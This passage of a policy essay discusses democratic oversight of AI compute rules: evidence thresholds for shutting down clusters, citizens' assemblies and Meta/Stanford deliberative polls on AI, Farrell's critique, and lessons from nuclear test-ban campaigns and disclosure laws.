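Analysts can estimate p, the probability of a violation, but how bad a missed violation (H) is compared with a mistaken shutdown (C) depends largely on what people value. If people think a missed violation is nine times as bad, officials should act once p exceeds 10 per cent. In the earlier example of workload classification, where one job in a thousand was covert training, only about one flag in 31 was correct. Shutting down a cluster on a flag alone would make sense only if a missed violation were at least 30 times as bad as a mistaken shutdown.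 A jury could debate whether it is that much worse without knowing how the classifier works.

Appeals involve a similar choice. A dangerous model keeps running if its owner can appeal before a shutdown, but an innocent hospital may lose its computers for a time if appeals come only afterwards. One compromise would be a shutdown order that lapses after three days unless a court renews it, with compensation for owners whose computers the government wrongly shut down.

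*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests a division of labour that fits this case. Citizens would set the limits of emergency powers in advance and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. Specialists would diagnose the incident, because that takes speed and may involve information too dangerous to share.

Questions for experts can't always be separated from questions for the public. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, who said that experts can tell us what is possible but we need public deliberation to tell us what is desirable. Yet an analyst who favours strict rules may lean towards a higher estimate of p, and the public's view of H depends on how dangerous a forbidden model would be, which experts dispute. People therefore need to hear from experts who disagree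 with each other.

Americans have publicly debated a rule that mixed technical and moral questions before. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about a decade over the formula that allocates kidneys for transplant. An early proposal favoured the young because it gave great weight to the extra years of life a transplant would bring. Statisticians could calculate those years, but they couldn't calculate whether the result was fair to a 60-year-old. The eventual compromise matched only the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest. This approach would be harder to use for AI rules. Kidney patients had an obvious stake that gave them a reason to stay involved, and a training-compute threshold would be badly out of date after ten years of discussion.

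### What happened when people deliberated about AI

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens study a single issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. Researchers have since tried shorter versions. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group hears evidence, deliberates and agrees on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, participants don't have to agree; they answer a survey, discuss the subject with one another and with experts, and answer the survey again.

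*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. They received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against the proposals. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue to speak, and they questioned panels of experts with competing views. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys as the participants but did not join the discussions.

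Meta and Stanford used the same method in November 2025 with 319 Americans, this time on glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The table shows some of the American results from Chang and colleagues and from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

| Forum | Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023 | Use past conversations without informing the user | 44% | 34% |
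| Chatbots, 2023 | Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 67% | 78% |
| AI glasses, 2025 | Have no rules on using the glasses in public | 36% | 24% |
| AI glasses, 2025 | Let workplaces and schools set their own rules | 63% | 80% |
| AI glasses, 2025 | Let governments decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% |

The first four changes are too large for sampling error to be a plausible explanation. The last could be due to chance, because the average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, while the share answering "don't know" fell from 11 to 3 per cent. More people wanted rules after deliberating, but 46 per cent still opposed letting governments make them. A weekend of discussion therefore might not persuade the public to support compute rules, which only governments can enforce.

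Chang and colleagues' description of their participants as "highly representative" is doubtful. Of the 4,082 Americans the pollsters interviewed, fewer than one in ten (393) took part. About 60 per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew's surveys at the time found that only about a fifth of American adults had tried ChatGPT. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender, education and race, but that doesn't correct for an interest in AI.

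Participants also left both events more positive about AI. The share of American participants who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent in 2023 and from 38 to 47 per cent in 2025. People may well like a technology better once they understand it. But Meta has a commercial interest in AI, since it sells AI glasses and runs a chatbot, so a government that wanted advice on compute should commission its own forum.

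None of the forums or assemblies described here was about compute. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum run with six companies, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. The event closest to legislation was an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms used in decisions about areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The lab reports in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part.

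Citizens' assemblies have been smaller and longer. In Snohomish County, Washington, 29 residents spent about 40 hours over three weekends discussing how the county itself should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 residents chosen by lot produced 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

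The evidence that an assembly could handle compute rules is therefore indirect. Few people can picture a register of computing clusters, though most can picture a chatbot using their old conversations. An organiser would do better to start with the shut-off, because its choices resemble ones people know. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that Britain set up a standing assembly on AI, which could return to the subject as the technology changes.

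### Who sets the agenda

The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, objects that such exercises amount to democracy without the politics. His main example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments. OpenAI suggested asking representative groups of people how an AI system should treat disputed views or criticise public figures, questions that AI companies find a nuisance. It didn't suggest asking who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money, and it didn't promise to follow the results. The participants also answer to nobody, and the group has usually broken up by the time other people hear its conclusions and want to complain.

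Farrell thinks real democracy is a struggle between organised groups over power and resources, and that its achievement is to keep the struggle peaceful and fairly productive. Replacing that struggle with polite discussion removes the pressure that forces the powerful to give something up.

Nobody at Meta's forums could have told the company how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Siu (2025), who helps run the Stanford forums, also says in *Let the Public Govern AI* that voluntary experiments aren't enough.

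The objection has less force when a parliament convenes the assembly and acts on the result. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then returned the question to political debate by calling a referendum. Both sides campaigned hard, and 66 per cent voted for the change in 2018. In France, by contrast, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

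Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power a process really has:

| Level | What the public process can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Advise, when the authority asks |
| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure |
| 3 | Make a binding decision |
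| 4 | Make binding decisions whenever a condition agreed in advance is met |
| 5 | Also decide when and how such processes take place |

The Meta forums appear to be at level 1. A shut-off law at level 2 could let an assembly write the standard of evidence, which would apply unless Congress voted to change it. At level 4, every use of the shut-off would automatically convene an assembly, and the government would have to follow its ruling. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to a higher level when participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because the authority would be binding itself to a bad decision. The low turnout in 2023 is a reason to begin at level 2.

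### Challenging a decision after somebody has made it

An assembly usually meets before a decision, whereas Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, focus more on what people can do after a company has made a bad one. Existing rights of appeal mostly serve individuals with a personal complaint, such as a user whose post a platform has removed. Cohen and Suzor want groups to be able to challenge decisions on the public's behalf. Such challenges would matter for compute because, if a developer trained a dangerous model without reporting it, millions of people might bear a small risk but none of them could show a court a loss of their own.

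Cohen and Suzor say that contesting decisions requires groups able to organise, power divided among bodies that check one another, and information from sources other than the company. Their best example is Robodebt, an automated scheme through which the Australian government demanded money back from welfare recipients. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and Senate inquiries helped to expose it, and a Royal Commission followed. People who received a false bill could tell that something was wrong without finding the mathematical flaw.

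Formally dividing power may not be enough. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to put the public interest above profit, but when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without a clear explanation, staff and investors forced his return. Cohen and Suzor conclude that many partly independent people should check a company, and that they should be protected from dismissal. The same protection would help the outside evaluators whom AI companies now invite in.

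This kind of challenge is hard to bring under American chip law because export controls are exempt from the usual court review. Congress could let recognised groups challenge a decision before a closed court, where security-cleared lawyers would examine the secret evidence. The drawback is that companies could use this right too, and they can afford more lawyers.

### What campaigners did about nuclear weapons

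A right to object does little good if nobody cares enough to use it. The campaigns against nuclear weapons got millions of people to care about a subject at least as technical as chips.

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and a crew member died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk. From 1958, volunteers in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth so that researchers could measure how much strontium-90 children had absorbed. Parents didn't need to know how a bomb worked to object to radioactive material in their children's bodies.

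Governments then had to explain how they would detect cheating. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 160 to 170 land stations, with some ships, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Small underground tests held up agreement because they looked like earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year while the Soviet Union offered three. That summer's treaty avoided the problem by allowing underground testing to continue and banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside.

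The fallout declined, public interest faded and the nuclear arms race continued with underground tests. Something similar could happen with data centres. If developers installed quieter cooling and paid for their own power lines, many neighbours might be satisfied, though the public would still not know what the chips were being used for.

The second campaign made verification central to the argument. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was simple enough to put on a ballot paper. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, rallied for it in New York in June 1982, and that November voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures.

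The Reagan administration objected that nobody could verify a freeze. Campaigners answered that a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial limit, since any new missile would be a violation. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, so private citizens had shown that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and the freeze never happened. It is still debatable how much the movement contributed to the arms treaty of 1987, which did include inspections.

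The campaigners' point about simplicity also applies to compute. A ban on training runs above a set limit is simpler to enforce than a cap on capabilities compute, because any run above the limit is a violation, whereas a cap requires inspectors to decide what each job was for. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. People had seen what a nuclear bomb did to a city, while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Seismometers can pick up a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but training runs can't be detected this way. Voters also didn't have to give up anything they used when they voted to stop building missiles, whereas the chips that train models also serve more than a billion people.

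A freeze on chips would also become less effective over time in a way that a freeze on missiles didn't, because better algorithms do more with the same chips. If algorithms kept improving at the nine-month doubling rate, a cluster with no added chips could do after one year what would have taken two and a half times as many chips at the start. Campaigners would need a demand that also covered algorithms or capabilities, and that would be much harder to state briefly on a ballot paper.

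### Disclosure and elected oversight

Published compute accounts, like those Dean and Larsen propose, would give campaigners facts to use. Some evidence suggests that dull figures can have this effect. After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. Few people read the tables, but newspapers used them to name the worst local polluters, and reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Disclosure doesn't explain the whole decline, because other environmental rules also became stricter and some factories may only have changed how they counted.

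Compute accounts would need the same legal force, as well as common definitions and outside audits. Cohen and Suzor warn that companies can steer scrutiny by choosing what to publish. When online platforms opened archives of political advertising, the contents influenced what journalists wrote about. Cohen and Suzor therefore suggest something like a freedom-of-information law for technology companies, so that outsiders can request records the companies didn't offer. After a delay, and with trade secrets removed, New York could also publish the accident reports that its AI law exempts from public records requests.

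Some evidence will have to stay secret, and the public depends on elected representatives to assess it. Those representatives need technical advice from people who don't work for the industry. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which in 1988 published a study of how well seismology could verify limits on nuclear tests. Members could read it instead of relying on the Pentagon or campaigners. The office cost roughly $20 million a year, about twice what Nvidia spent campaigning for chip sales to China, and Congress closed it in 1995.

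Representatives must also be able to tell voters when something is wrong. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining. The public found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks. Congress could require the Commerce Department to publish every chip waiver it grants and the reason for it, keeping only the sensitive details in a classified annex.

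Oversight also needs votes that people can look up. Quiet politics favours those who are already organised. A recorded vote on a single question, such as whether periodic audits are enough, would give everyone else something to raise at the next election, which a vote on the whole defence bill won't do.
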